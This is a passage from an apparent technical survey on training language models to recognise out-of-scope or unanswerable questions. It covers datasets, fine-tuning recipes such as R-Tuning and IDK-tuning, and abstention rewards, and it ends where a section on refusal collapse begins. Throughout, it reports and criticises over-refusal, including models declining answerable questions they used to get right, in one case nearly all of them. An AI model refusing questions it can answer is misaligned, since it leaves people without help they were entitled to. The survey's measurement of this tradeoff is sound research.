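Outliers can also be manufactured close to the supported requests. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, mix the embeddings of two queries with different intents:

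*h* = θ*h*₁ + (1 − θ)*h*₂

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the mixture *h* becomes an example of "none of these". For the library, *h*₁ might come from "renew my book" and *h*₂ from "reserve a room". The researchers trained BERT on part of CLINC150's list and measured F1 on everything outside that part.

| Outliers used in training | A quarter of intents known | Three-quarters known |
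|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text only | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures only | 87.8 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 86.3 |

Mixtures helped far more than unrelated text, and the two together worked best. But using too many mixtures can reduce accuracy. On a banking dataset, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used 5,000 in each training batch instead of 400. They suspect that some mixtures fell within a supported intent, which is hard to check because a mixture is a list of numbers with no corresponding sentence to read.

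A language model can write out-of-scope examples as readable text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write examples for training detectors of toxic and harmful text. In the harm task, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, the detector accepted no mathematics or programming problems, but it accepted 56% and 66% of texts in two sets about other kinds of harm. A detector trained on real examples from those two sets still accepted 22% and 51%, while a plain softmax threshold accepted about 90% and 93%. The synthetic examples therefore reduced errors on these closer cases, but by less than real examples did.

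*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes out-of-scope examples from ordinary supported queries. Each example gives a language model a query and three candidate intents, and in the out-of-scope examples none of the three fits the query. The same query also appears with its correct intent among the candidates, so the model can't infer the label from the query's wording alone.

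This fine-tuning raised the out-of-scope recall of Llama 3.1 8B from 40% to 70% on real conversations from a commercial assistant, while precision stayed at about 51%. Accuracy on supported queries rose from 77% to 86% on the same conversations but fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points on three public datasets. The positive examples use the candidates that an earlier classifier ranked highest, which tend to be related, while the negative examples use random ones. A model could therefore learn to decline just because the candidates are unrelated to each other.

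Recent language models can also recognize out-of-scope queries without any training examples. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, CLINC150's list of intents and let it reply that a query was out of scope. They compared it with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the full dataset with 250 out-of-scope examples.

| System | Accuracy on supported queries | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision (calculated from recall and F1) |
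|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 84% |

With the same number of negatives, RoBERTa's recall is almost the same as BERT's in 2019. Haiku caught many more out-of-scope queries but made more mistakes on supported ones. It also worked with a new list of intents, scoring about 94% on each half of the intents, while a RoBERTa trained on one half scored zero on the other because it could not output the new labels. Reading the list seems to work better for rejecting queries than learning from a few hundred negatives. However, Rodrigues and Vas used only CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, not the close, withheld intents that Zhang and colleagues found much harder.

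### Making an answerable question unanswerable

When an assistant answers from documents, the label depends on the question and the passage together, so developers can make a negative by changing either. Suppose the library's website has this passage:

> The Riverside branch lends museum passes for seven days. A late pass costs $2 a day. Board games go out for three weeks.

The table shows eight common ways to make out-of-scope training examples, each applied to the same example. A patron asks, "How much do I owe for a museum pass returned three days late?" The answer is $6.

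| Construction | Result | Information removed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | A paragraph about whale migration | Everything relevant | Topic, wording and usually length |
| Empty passage | No text | Everything | Length falls to zero |
| Similar passage | "The Hillside branch lends museum passes for two weeks. Patrons can reserve one online." | The fee | Wording and often length, but not the topic |
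| Deleted sentence | The passage without its second sentence | The fee | The passage is shorter and may read abruptly |
| Replaced sentence | The second sentence becomes "A lost pass costs $40." | The fee | A new sentence, which may fit badly and offers a tempting wrong answer |
| Edited question | "How much do I owe for a museum pass I lost?" | None, but the question now needs a fact the passage never had | The question's wording |
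| Removed quantity | "A late pass costs a daily fee." | The $2 | One number fewer, and vaguer wording |
| Invented entity | "How much do I owe for a Veltrani pass returned three days late?" | None, since no source covers the pass | An unfamiliar name |

No construction changes only the availability of the answer.

Random pairing takes the least work, but its examples are usually the easiest to recognize as out of scope. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes a dataset that paired pictures with random questions, most of which had nothing to do with the picture. A later dataset started from a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and looked for a similar picture that broke its premise, in this case one with dry ground. Because the question is the same and the two pictures look alike, a system has to use the state of the ground to tell whether the question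 applies.

### People as authors of negatives

When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang created SQuAD 2.0 (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018), they set two requirements for its unanswerable questions. Each question must be relevant to its passage, or a system could reject it by counting shared words. The passage must also contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as a company's name if the question asks for a company. Otherwise, a system could decline to answer because it finds nothing of that type.

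"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" describes how crowd workers wrote questions that Wikipedia paragraphs couldn't answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style. One paragraph mentioned the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling that it didn't name. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", with the eagle act as the plausible wrong answer. The researchers collected 53,775 such questions.

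A strong system of the time scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, a system gets full marks for abstaining and zero for giving any answer. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that workers had chosen.

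Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the same system on two kinds of automatic negatives. It scored 83.0 when the negatives paired questions with similar paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers and antonyms in the questions. On the development set of SQuAD 2.0 it scored 67.6. The human-written questions were harder partly because they were more varied. The researchers sorted 100 of them by how they differed from the passage:

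- 21 replaced a name, number or date
- 20 used an antonym
- 15 asked for something incompatible with what the passage states
- 9 added or removed a negation
- 4 set a condition that nothing in the passage meets
- 24 asked for something else that the passage doesn't imply
- 7 were answerable after all

Most of these questions therefore clash with the passage in some way, and only about a quarter are plain omissions, like a patron's question about Christmas Eve hours. Davis classes all the truly unanswerable kinds as questions with an invalid premise, but this seems too broad. One of the 24, "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" (the plague bacterium), has a valid premise.

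### Automatic pipelines

Writing negatives by hand is slow, so Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, built a pipeline that makes hard ones automatically from existing answerable questions. It works in three steps:

1. For each question, a search program fetches the paragraphs that share the most distinctive words with it, leaving out the original paragraph.
2. Six small models train on a portion of these new pairs and then try the rest. The pipeline keeps a pair only if at least two of the six models attempt an answer.
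3. A filter removes pairs that are probably answerable, based on the models' confidence. The researchers set its cutoff with 200 pairs that they had labeled by hand.

The second step selects pairs that fool models, and some of these do contain an answer, so the third step is essential. Three experts reviewed 100 negatives from each of the pipeline's two sets and judged 6% and 5% of them answerable, slightly below the 7% for SQuAD 2.0.

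Tran and colleagues then trained six models on human-written negatives and on automatic ones. The table shows how often, on average, the models abstained on unanswerable questions. Both training sets used SQuAD's answerable questions. The last column uses real Google searches.

| Negatives used in training | SQuAD 2.0 negatives | AGent negatives | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2% | 49.4% | 60.6% |
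| AGent | 29.6% | 81.4% | 78.7% |

Models trained on one kind of negative example handled that kind much better than the other. Detecting one altered word in a question requires a different check from detecting that a sound question is paired with the wrong paragraph. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that models also catch fewer unanswerable questions when the questions share more words with the passage.

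The AGent models did better on Google searches, though results varied by about 13 points between models. The improvement didn't come only from abstaining more, because their score on answerable searches was only 3 points lower (41 against 44). Many of the unanswerable searches that Asai and Choi examined were valid questions paired with an article that didn't answer them. Matching questions with new paragraphs imitates that situation better than editing the questions does.

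### Mathematics problems and invented entities

Mathematics problems are convenient for making out-of-scope examples because they usually supply every number their solutions need. SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) draws on problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC and from other collections. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five kinds of edit SUM uses. Here is each edit applied to a library problem: "A late museum pass costs $2 a day. Ana returns hers three days late. How much does she owe?"

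- **Delete key information:** the problem no longer mentions the $2.
- **Make key information ambiguous:** Ana returns the pass "a few days late".
- **Add an unrealistic condition:** she returns it "minus three days late".
- **Ask about an unrelated object:** the question becomes how much she owes for a late board game.
- **Delete the question:** the text stops after the second sentence.

The first edit produces the clearest cases of missing information. In one example, the model must evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗, but the problem no longer defines the symbol. Adding an unrealistic condition is closer to introducing a false premise, and removing the question leaves nothing to answer. A single score on SUM therefore combines several abilities, including recognizing missing information and false premises.

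The choice of underlying problems also matters. When Liu and colleagues told models that they could reply "I don't know", Qwen3-14B did so on 54% of SUM's unanswerable problems and 82% of those in UMWP, a set built from simpler word problems. It solved 94% of UMWP's answerable problems but only 67% of SUM's. Missing conditions may be harder for a model to detect in problems that are harder for it to solve.

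Questions about invented entities test what a model learned in training rather than what a supplied passage contains. If nobody has ever used the name "Veltrani pass", no model can have learned its late fee. However, a model might decline because the name is strange and still answer wrongly about a real but obscure museum. ALCUNA, a dataset about living things, creates artificial organisms by altering the properties of real ones, which gives each a believable description.

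### Questions that people really ask

Some negatives arise without anyone making them. For the NewsQA dataset, people wrote questions after reading only a summary of a news article. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that only 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable, and some of those were mislabeled, so this is a slow way to gather negatives. The rate depends heavily on who asks the questions. Davis reports that 28% of the questions were unanswerable in VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. Many of the photographs were blurred or badly framed, which is rare in datasets built from good pictures on the web.

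Research on abstention often uses the datasets below. The last column gives the main difference between their answerable and unanswerable examples, apart from whether an answer exists.

| Dataset | How the negatives arose | Main other difference |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | People wrote questions that a Wikipedia paragraph seems to answer but doesn't | The question's wording |
| MuSiQue pairs | A question that needs several facts appears twice, once without a paragraph that one step needs | The set of paragraphs |
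| RepLiQA | People wrote documents about invented people and events, with some questions that the documents don't answer | The question |
| SUM | Five kinds of edit to competition mathematics | The problem's wording |
| UMWP | Edits to simpler word problems | The problem's wording |
| ALCUNA | A program altered the properties of real organisms to make artificial ones | Unfamiliar names |
| SelfAware | Researchers gathered questions without an agreed answer from websites | Origin, subject and style |
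| KUQ | People wrote questions about matters such as the future and unsolved problems | Origin and subject |

MuSiQue comes closest to offering minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the information that determines whether the question can be answered. RepLiQA instead uses invented documents to stop a model from answering with what it learned in training. SelfAware and KUQ take their answerable questions from existing question-answering datasets, so a classifier could separate a speculative question from a trivia question by its subject, without learning to tell what is known.

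To find out-of-scope examples for a particular model, developers ask it questions and collect the ones it gets wrong, because none of these datasets records what that model failed to learn.

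## How is a model taught to say "I don't know" about facts it never learned?

Questions collected this way are suitable only for training the model that failed them. Models trained on different text learn different facts, so an example that teaches one model to say "I don't know" about a fact it never learned may teach another to say it about a question it can answer correctly.

### The basic recipe

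Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe a common form of the method in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, using about 87,000 trivia questions and their answers from TriviaQA.

1. Ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ.
2. Count how many of the ten replies contain the right answer.
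3. Mark the question "known" if that share reaches a chosen cut-off, and "unknown" if it doesn't.
4. Write the target reply. For a known question, this is one of the model's own correct answers. For an unknown question, it is a fixed sentence saying that the question is beyond the model's knowledge.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their target replies.

The cut-off matters a great deal. Suppose the library's supplier tests a model on three questions:

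| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" | 9 | Known | Known | Unknown |
| "Which George Eliot novel is set in Renaissance Florence?" | 5 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Who ran the Riverside branch in 1931?" | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With a cut-off of 1.0, the model learns to decline all three questions, including one it nearly always gets right. Cheng and colleagues used 1.0 for most of their experiments. As they raised the cut-off, the model gave fewer right answers and declined more. Their main score also went up. It measures the share of replies that are either correct answers or refusals of "unknown" questions. Part of that rise follows from the definition, since a strict cut-off counts declining the *Middlemarch* question as a success.

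This cut-off works like a confidence threshold, but training builds it into the weights, so the library can't adjust it later. Cheng and colleagues tried to get around this by combining the datasets from every cut-off and stating the desired confidence level in each prompt. The resulting model can switch between cautious and bold behavior without retraining, though Moon's later experiments suggest that this control may depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

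Labels that mark questions as known or unknown work badly when they come from testing a different model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels from Baichuan2 7B, Llama 2 answered only 8.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 28.6% when they used its own labels. The Baichuan2 set also contained more "unknown" questions, which probably explains some of the difference.

### R-Tuning and the claim of a "meta-skill"

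Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier, simpler version in *R-Tuning*. They ask the model each question once and compare its answer with the right one. This takes little compute, but one attempt isn't enough to distinguish a question the model always gets right from one it gets right half the time.

In R-Tuning, every training target contains the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. At test time, the model answers and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. Its confidence score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", so that the model either answers or declines.

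In another variant, R-Tuning-U, nobody needs to know the right answers to sort the questions. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers,

*u* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer *a*. Entropy is zero if all ten agree and grows as the answers spread out. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. R-Tuning-U scored higher than the standard version in 8 of 12 comparisons, but it marks half the questions as unsure however much the model knows.

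Zhang and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to new subjects by splitting two datasets by topic and training on one part of each. ParaRel asks for simple facts, such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table shows average precision on the topics left out of training. This score is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The comparison models had ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers, without statements about being sure.

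| Base model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six cases, and by a wide margin only with the largest model. Average precision is also an awkward measure of whether a model recognizes its limits, because it rises when the model gets more answers right. Even a random ranking scores about as high as the model's accuracy.

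Zhang and colleagues then trained on a mixture of five datasets and tested on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning scored 1 to 5 points higher at all three model sizes, and they concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that transfers across tasks. One new dataset is limited evidence for such a broad claim. HaluEval also resembles HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, because both supply background text and include questions that compare two things. On the five training datasets, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in 6 of 15 comparisons, according to appendix tables in the first version of *R-Tuning*. With the 7B model on MMLU, R-Tuning scored 54.2 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.9.

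The variant that either answers or declines gives better evidence that the model learned something about its own knowledge. On the unfamiliar ParaRel topics, the tuned 7B model answered 28% of the questions and got 70% of those right. The original model got 63% of those same answered questions right, compared with 34% of all the questions. The tuned model therefore tended to answer questions that the original model was more likely to get right. But it also declined many questions that the original model had answered correctly, and its right answers fell from 34% of all the questions to about 20%.

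### What over-refusal costs

Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows the same cost more directly. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered 45% of the test questions correctly in all ten attempts. After fine-tuning, it declined 43% of those, although it now gave wrong answers to only 6% of the whole test. (Training on preferences between answers and refusals, a relative of reinforcement learning, recovered many of the lost answers.)

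Zhu, Ma and colleagues measured the tradeoff for Llama 3 8B in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). They trained one version on MMLU and tested it on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions. They trained another on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many right answers the basic recipe lost for each wrong answer it prevented.

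| Test | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong after | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8% / 33.1% | 63.9% / 21.6% | 0.25 |
| ARC | 80.6% / 19.5% | 79.4% / 16.2% | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% / 33.2% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 1.07 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% / 59.7% | 17.2% / 25.6% | 0.68 |

If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the training improves the score when *k* is greater than the number in the last column. That number was low for multiple-choice questions. For TriviaQA, the training was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least slightly more harm than a right answer did good.

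The "I don't know" labels don't account for all of this loss. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary answers instead, its share of right answers fell to 55.0% on TriviaQA and 21.0% on Natural Questions. A fair estimate of over-refusal should therefore compare the tuned model with both the original and a model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

Newer tests still show a tradeoff between answering and abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026) examined Trust-Align, which fine-tunes models to decline when the documents they receive don't state the answer. Training raised a 3B model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Before training, it could correctly answer 43% of the answerable questions that it now declined. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because *DeclineCraft* accepts answers from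 a model's weights, while Trust-Align teaches models not to rely on them. Even so, *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moved models along the existing tradeoff without improving it.

### Doubtful labels and outdated labels

Some over-refusal probably comes from wrong labels, since one wording of a question can make a known fact look unknown. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested each question under 30 wordings. Of the questions that each model answered correctly under only some wordings, Gemma, a Google model, typically got the answer right under just 17% of the wordings, and Llama under 13%. The basic recipe would usually label such a question "unknown", even though the weights contain the answer.

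Similar questions can also get opposite labels. If the model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" correctly but fails on "Who wrote *Romola*?", it has to learn to answer the first and decline the second, though its activations for the two may be almost the same. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in the training data and argue that these pairs teach the model to decline too often.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, deal with doubtful cases by leaving them out. Their method, GeoDe, first sorts 10,000 TriviaQA questions by whether the model answered them correctly. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict which group a question belongs to. If **x** is the list of activations, **w** the probe's weights and *b* a constant, the question's signed distance from the boundary between the groups is

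*d* = (**w** · **x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖.

A large positive *d* suggests that the model knows the answer, and a large negative *d* that it doesn't. GeoDe applies the probe to the remaining questions, keeps the quarter that lie farthest from the boundary, and fine-tunes on those. Questions on the positive side keep their answers, and those on the negative side get "I don't know" as the target.

The main score combines two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for declining unknown ones. The table shows how Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored after training on different examples.

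| Training examples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| GeoDe, the quarter farthest from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GeoDe, the quarter nearest the boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Removing doubtful examples improved the results, while removing examples the model was clear about made them worse. The gains are small, and a developer could get nearly half of them without a probe by discarding every question whose ten answers were mixed. GeoDe's advantage over R-Tuning was larger for Llama 3 8B on unfamiliar datasets. On Natural Questions, for example, GeoDe scored 64.0 and R-Tuning scored 58.7.

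Cleaner labels did not remove the tradeoff between errors and refusals. An and colleagues varied the share of training examples that kept their answers while holding the total at 20,000. As that share rose, both right and wrong answers became more common. They list over-refusal among the method's limitations.

A correct label can become false during fine-tuning, because the developer tests the model only once, beforehand, and the labels stay fixed while the model changes. If the model becomes able to answer a question partway through, the labels still train it to decline. This is especially likely with R-Tuning's standard version, because each example labeled "I am unsure" also contains the answer the model lacked.

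To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, with no "I don't know" examples, a method they call rehearsal training. They then retested the model on the questions it had found hard. Among questions with an initial score below 0.5, 69% improved on MMLU and between 12% and 22.5% improved on TriviaQA, where the result depended on the amount of rehearsal.

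The MMLU score is the probability the model assigns to the right option, so even a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as an improvement. The MMLU figure therefore doesn't mean that 69% of the "unknown" labels were wrong. The TriviaQA score is the share of right answers in ten attempts, which is too coarse to register such a small change. Neither result shows how many questions crossed the cut-off, but together they show that the labels can become outdated and that the rate depends on the kind of question and how the researchers score it.

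Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, drops every "unknown" question whose score rose during rehearsal. It then keeps the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. The results don't clearly support their claim that this cures over-refusal. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers to 9.6% of the questions with CRaFT, compared with 21.6% under the basic recipe, but its right answers fell from 63.9% to 53.3% and it declined more than twice as many questions. CRaFT still scored better on the paper's own measure. On Natural Questions, it gave slightly more right answers than the basic recipe, but also more wrong ones.

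### An "I don't know" token

A different approach, called IDK-tuning, recalculates the label at every step of training. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) add a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary and continue its original training on ordinary text, without needing question-answer pairs.

Normally, the training target is the token that actually comes next. IDK-tuning moves some of the target to [IDK] whenever the model's top prediction is wrong. The amount moved is

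λ = Π × (1 − *p*(right token) / *p*(top token)),

where *p* is the probability the model currently assigns and Π is a limit, set at ½. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target becomes 70% "France" and 30% [IDK]. If "France" is already the top prediction, λ is zero. In that case the researchers add a penalty, −log(1 − *p*([IDK])), for any probability the model still gives to [IDK].

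Because λ depends on the model's current predictions, the signal weakens as the model learns a fact and disappears once it predicts the correct token. The limit of ½ keeps [IDK] from becoming a better target than the correct token.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on a billion tokens and tested it on sentences with a missing fact. On sentences made from TriviaQA, the model declined more than a quarter of the items but still answered 52.0% of all items correctly, the same share as before this training. Its accuracy on the items it did answer rose from 52.0% to 72.5%.

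Results were less favorable on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but right answers fell from 35.5% to 20.5% of all questions, a larger loss than the "small" one described in the paper's summary. A baseline that samples several answers and checks whether most share a meaning did nearly as well on both datasets. IDK-tuning's practical advantage is that it needs only one answer per question. It also seems to need a reasonably capable model, because the share of right answers collapsed in the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million weights.

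### Separating recognition from answering

In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) divide the training into two stages. Their "unknown" questions are ones that the supplied text doesn't answer, so the experiment is more about reading documents than recalling facts learned in training. It still shows what happens to abstention when developers try to restore a model's ability to answer.

In the first stage, Llama 2 7B Chat learns to label question-and-text pairs as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The second stage teaches it to follow every instruction in a prompt. For this stage, GPT-4 wrote replies to ordinary questions with extra requirements, such as a word limit, and checked that each reply met them.

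| Training | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The third row shows the risk of fine-tuning a model after teaching it to abstain. Training on ordinary question answering restored the right answers but left the model worse at declining than it had been at the start. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites evidence that fine-tuning can erode abstention.

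The second stage avoided this, but its success depended on the response format. When the researchers asked models to answer first and then judge whether the text was sufficient, the two-stage model recognized only 66.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 84.0% after the first stage alone. In the main test, the model may have succeeded partly because it followed the instruction to write "Not Provided." *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that receive retrieved passages.

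### What a 98% abstention rate can show

Many papers also test their models on sets in which every question is unanswerable. An and colleagues used ALCUNA (questions about artificial organisms), SelfAware (questions without an agreed answer) and FalseQA (questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats). The table gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer. The GeoDe rows use the version whose probe reads the question before the model answers.

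| Model | Method | ALCUNA | FalseQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 78.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | R-Tuning | 98.3% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | GeoDe | 98.2% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt only | 85.9% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | R-Tuning | 78.2% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | GeoDe | 94.5% | 67.6% | 88.3% |

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% in every column, so rates near 98% don't show how well the model recognizes what it knows. Judging that would also require its over-refusal rate, which is how often it says "I don't know" to questions it can answer, and that rate is missing.

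In the first version of *R-Tuning*, the variant that either answers or declines, applied to OpenLLaMA 3B, refused 98.3% to 99.9% of the questions in three unanswerable sets. The same base model, trained on MMLU with the same method, also refused 97.6% of the MMLU questions from unfamiliar subjects, all of which have answers. It got about a quarter of the remaining questions right, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

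High abstention rates also need to be compared with a baseline. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning brought the abstention rate on ALCUNA to 98.0%, but telling the model to admit ignorance in a prompt, without fine-tuning, had already produced 91.7%.

A better test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses equal numbers of each, so a model that refuses everything makes the right choice only half the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out a further problem with SelfAware. Nobody can answer its unanswerable questions, so declining them doesn't test what a particular model knows.

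An and colleagues noticed that models declined questions about invented organisms more readily than questions about familiar things, and they suggest that familiar names create an illusion of knowledge. In their results, every method on both models declined more questions from ALCUNA, the set about invented organisms, than from FalseQA, but the comparison with SelfAware was mixed. FalseQA also differs from ALCUNA because its questions rest on false premises. The best reply to a question that assumes mice catch cats is that they don't, but the test counts a reply as an abstention only if it contains "I don't know". Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be models correcting a false premise.

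*PhantomBench* (2026) found, in partial contrast, that a model's behavior on nonexistent concepts reliably indicates how it behaves on rare real ones. Both findings can be true, since a rare name may be about as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one. Asking the library's assistant about a "Veltrani pass" could then indicate how it would handle questions about an obscure museum, but would reveal little about its errors on a famous one.

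### A developer's published recipe

Developers who publish their training data in detail are rare, which makes *K2-Horizon* (2026) useful. It documents six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion weights. Its abstention data begin with the question instead of the model's success rate:

1. Programs collect passages from public sources in many fields.
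2. A language model writes six short factual questions from each passage, with answers and supporting quotations. Filters reject questions that give away the answer or refer to "the passage", and another check confirms that the passage supports the answer.
3. A language model reviews each question. General facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. If the answer depends on a particular product, record or place, or may have changed since the passage appeared, [IDK] replaces it.
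4. A model attempts each question four times, with a prompt that allows it to abstain. The developers keep fully correct answers and abstentions, and discard wrong or partly correct answers.

The prompt comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong guesses compared with abstentions.

Under these rules, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" keeps its answer, but "What is the fine for a late book?" becomes an [IDK] question because the fine depends on the library and the date. Much of this training teaches a model to notice that a question is missing a detail, which is a different skill from noticing that it never learned a fact.

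The fourth step is closer to the basic recipe, since it keeps both replies when a model answers a question correctly on one attempt and abstains on another. But if the model answers a clear question incorrectly on all four attempts, R-Tuning would probably mark the answer "unsure", and Cheng and colleagues would replace it with a refusal, while *K2-Horizon* discards all four replies. An obscure fact therefore provides an example of abstention only if the model already declined to answer at least once.

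## Can rewards teach a model when to decline?

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" requires deciding beforehand which questions should get that reply, and those decisions can become outdated during training. Reinforcement learning doesn't require them, because the reward depends on how the model's own attempts turn out. The model's learned behavior around declining then depends on the size of the reward for abstaining.

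### Three outcomes instead of two

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, but the reward has a more direct effect because it changes the model's weights.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, explain how this works in GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

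advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Suppose the library's assistant answers "Who ran the Riverside branch in 1931?" twice, once with an invented name and once with "I don't know". Both replies earn the same reward, so both have an advantage of zero. If a third reply happens to be right, the abstention falls below the average and its advantage becomes negative. Training with this reward therefore never makes abstentions more likely and sometimes makes them less likely.

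The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, *c* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, with *c* between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so answering earns more than abstaining when *p* is above *c*. Nobody has to label the out-of-scope questions, because the model's success rate on each question determines which choice earns more. If the model learns a fact during training, its attempts start to succeed and answering becomes the better choice.

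Wei and colleagues use rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which are equivalent to *c* = 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. It instead varies the abstention reward with the share of attempts that succeed, from +1 when all fail to −1 when all succeed.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows the model's results on CRAG's test questions when it was given retrieved documents. The last column is calculated from the other two.

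| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward halved the wrong answers but reduced right ones by 3.7 points. The loss of right answers was larger where the model had little relevant knowledge. On MuSiQue without documents, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

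### How training collapses into constant refusal

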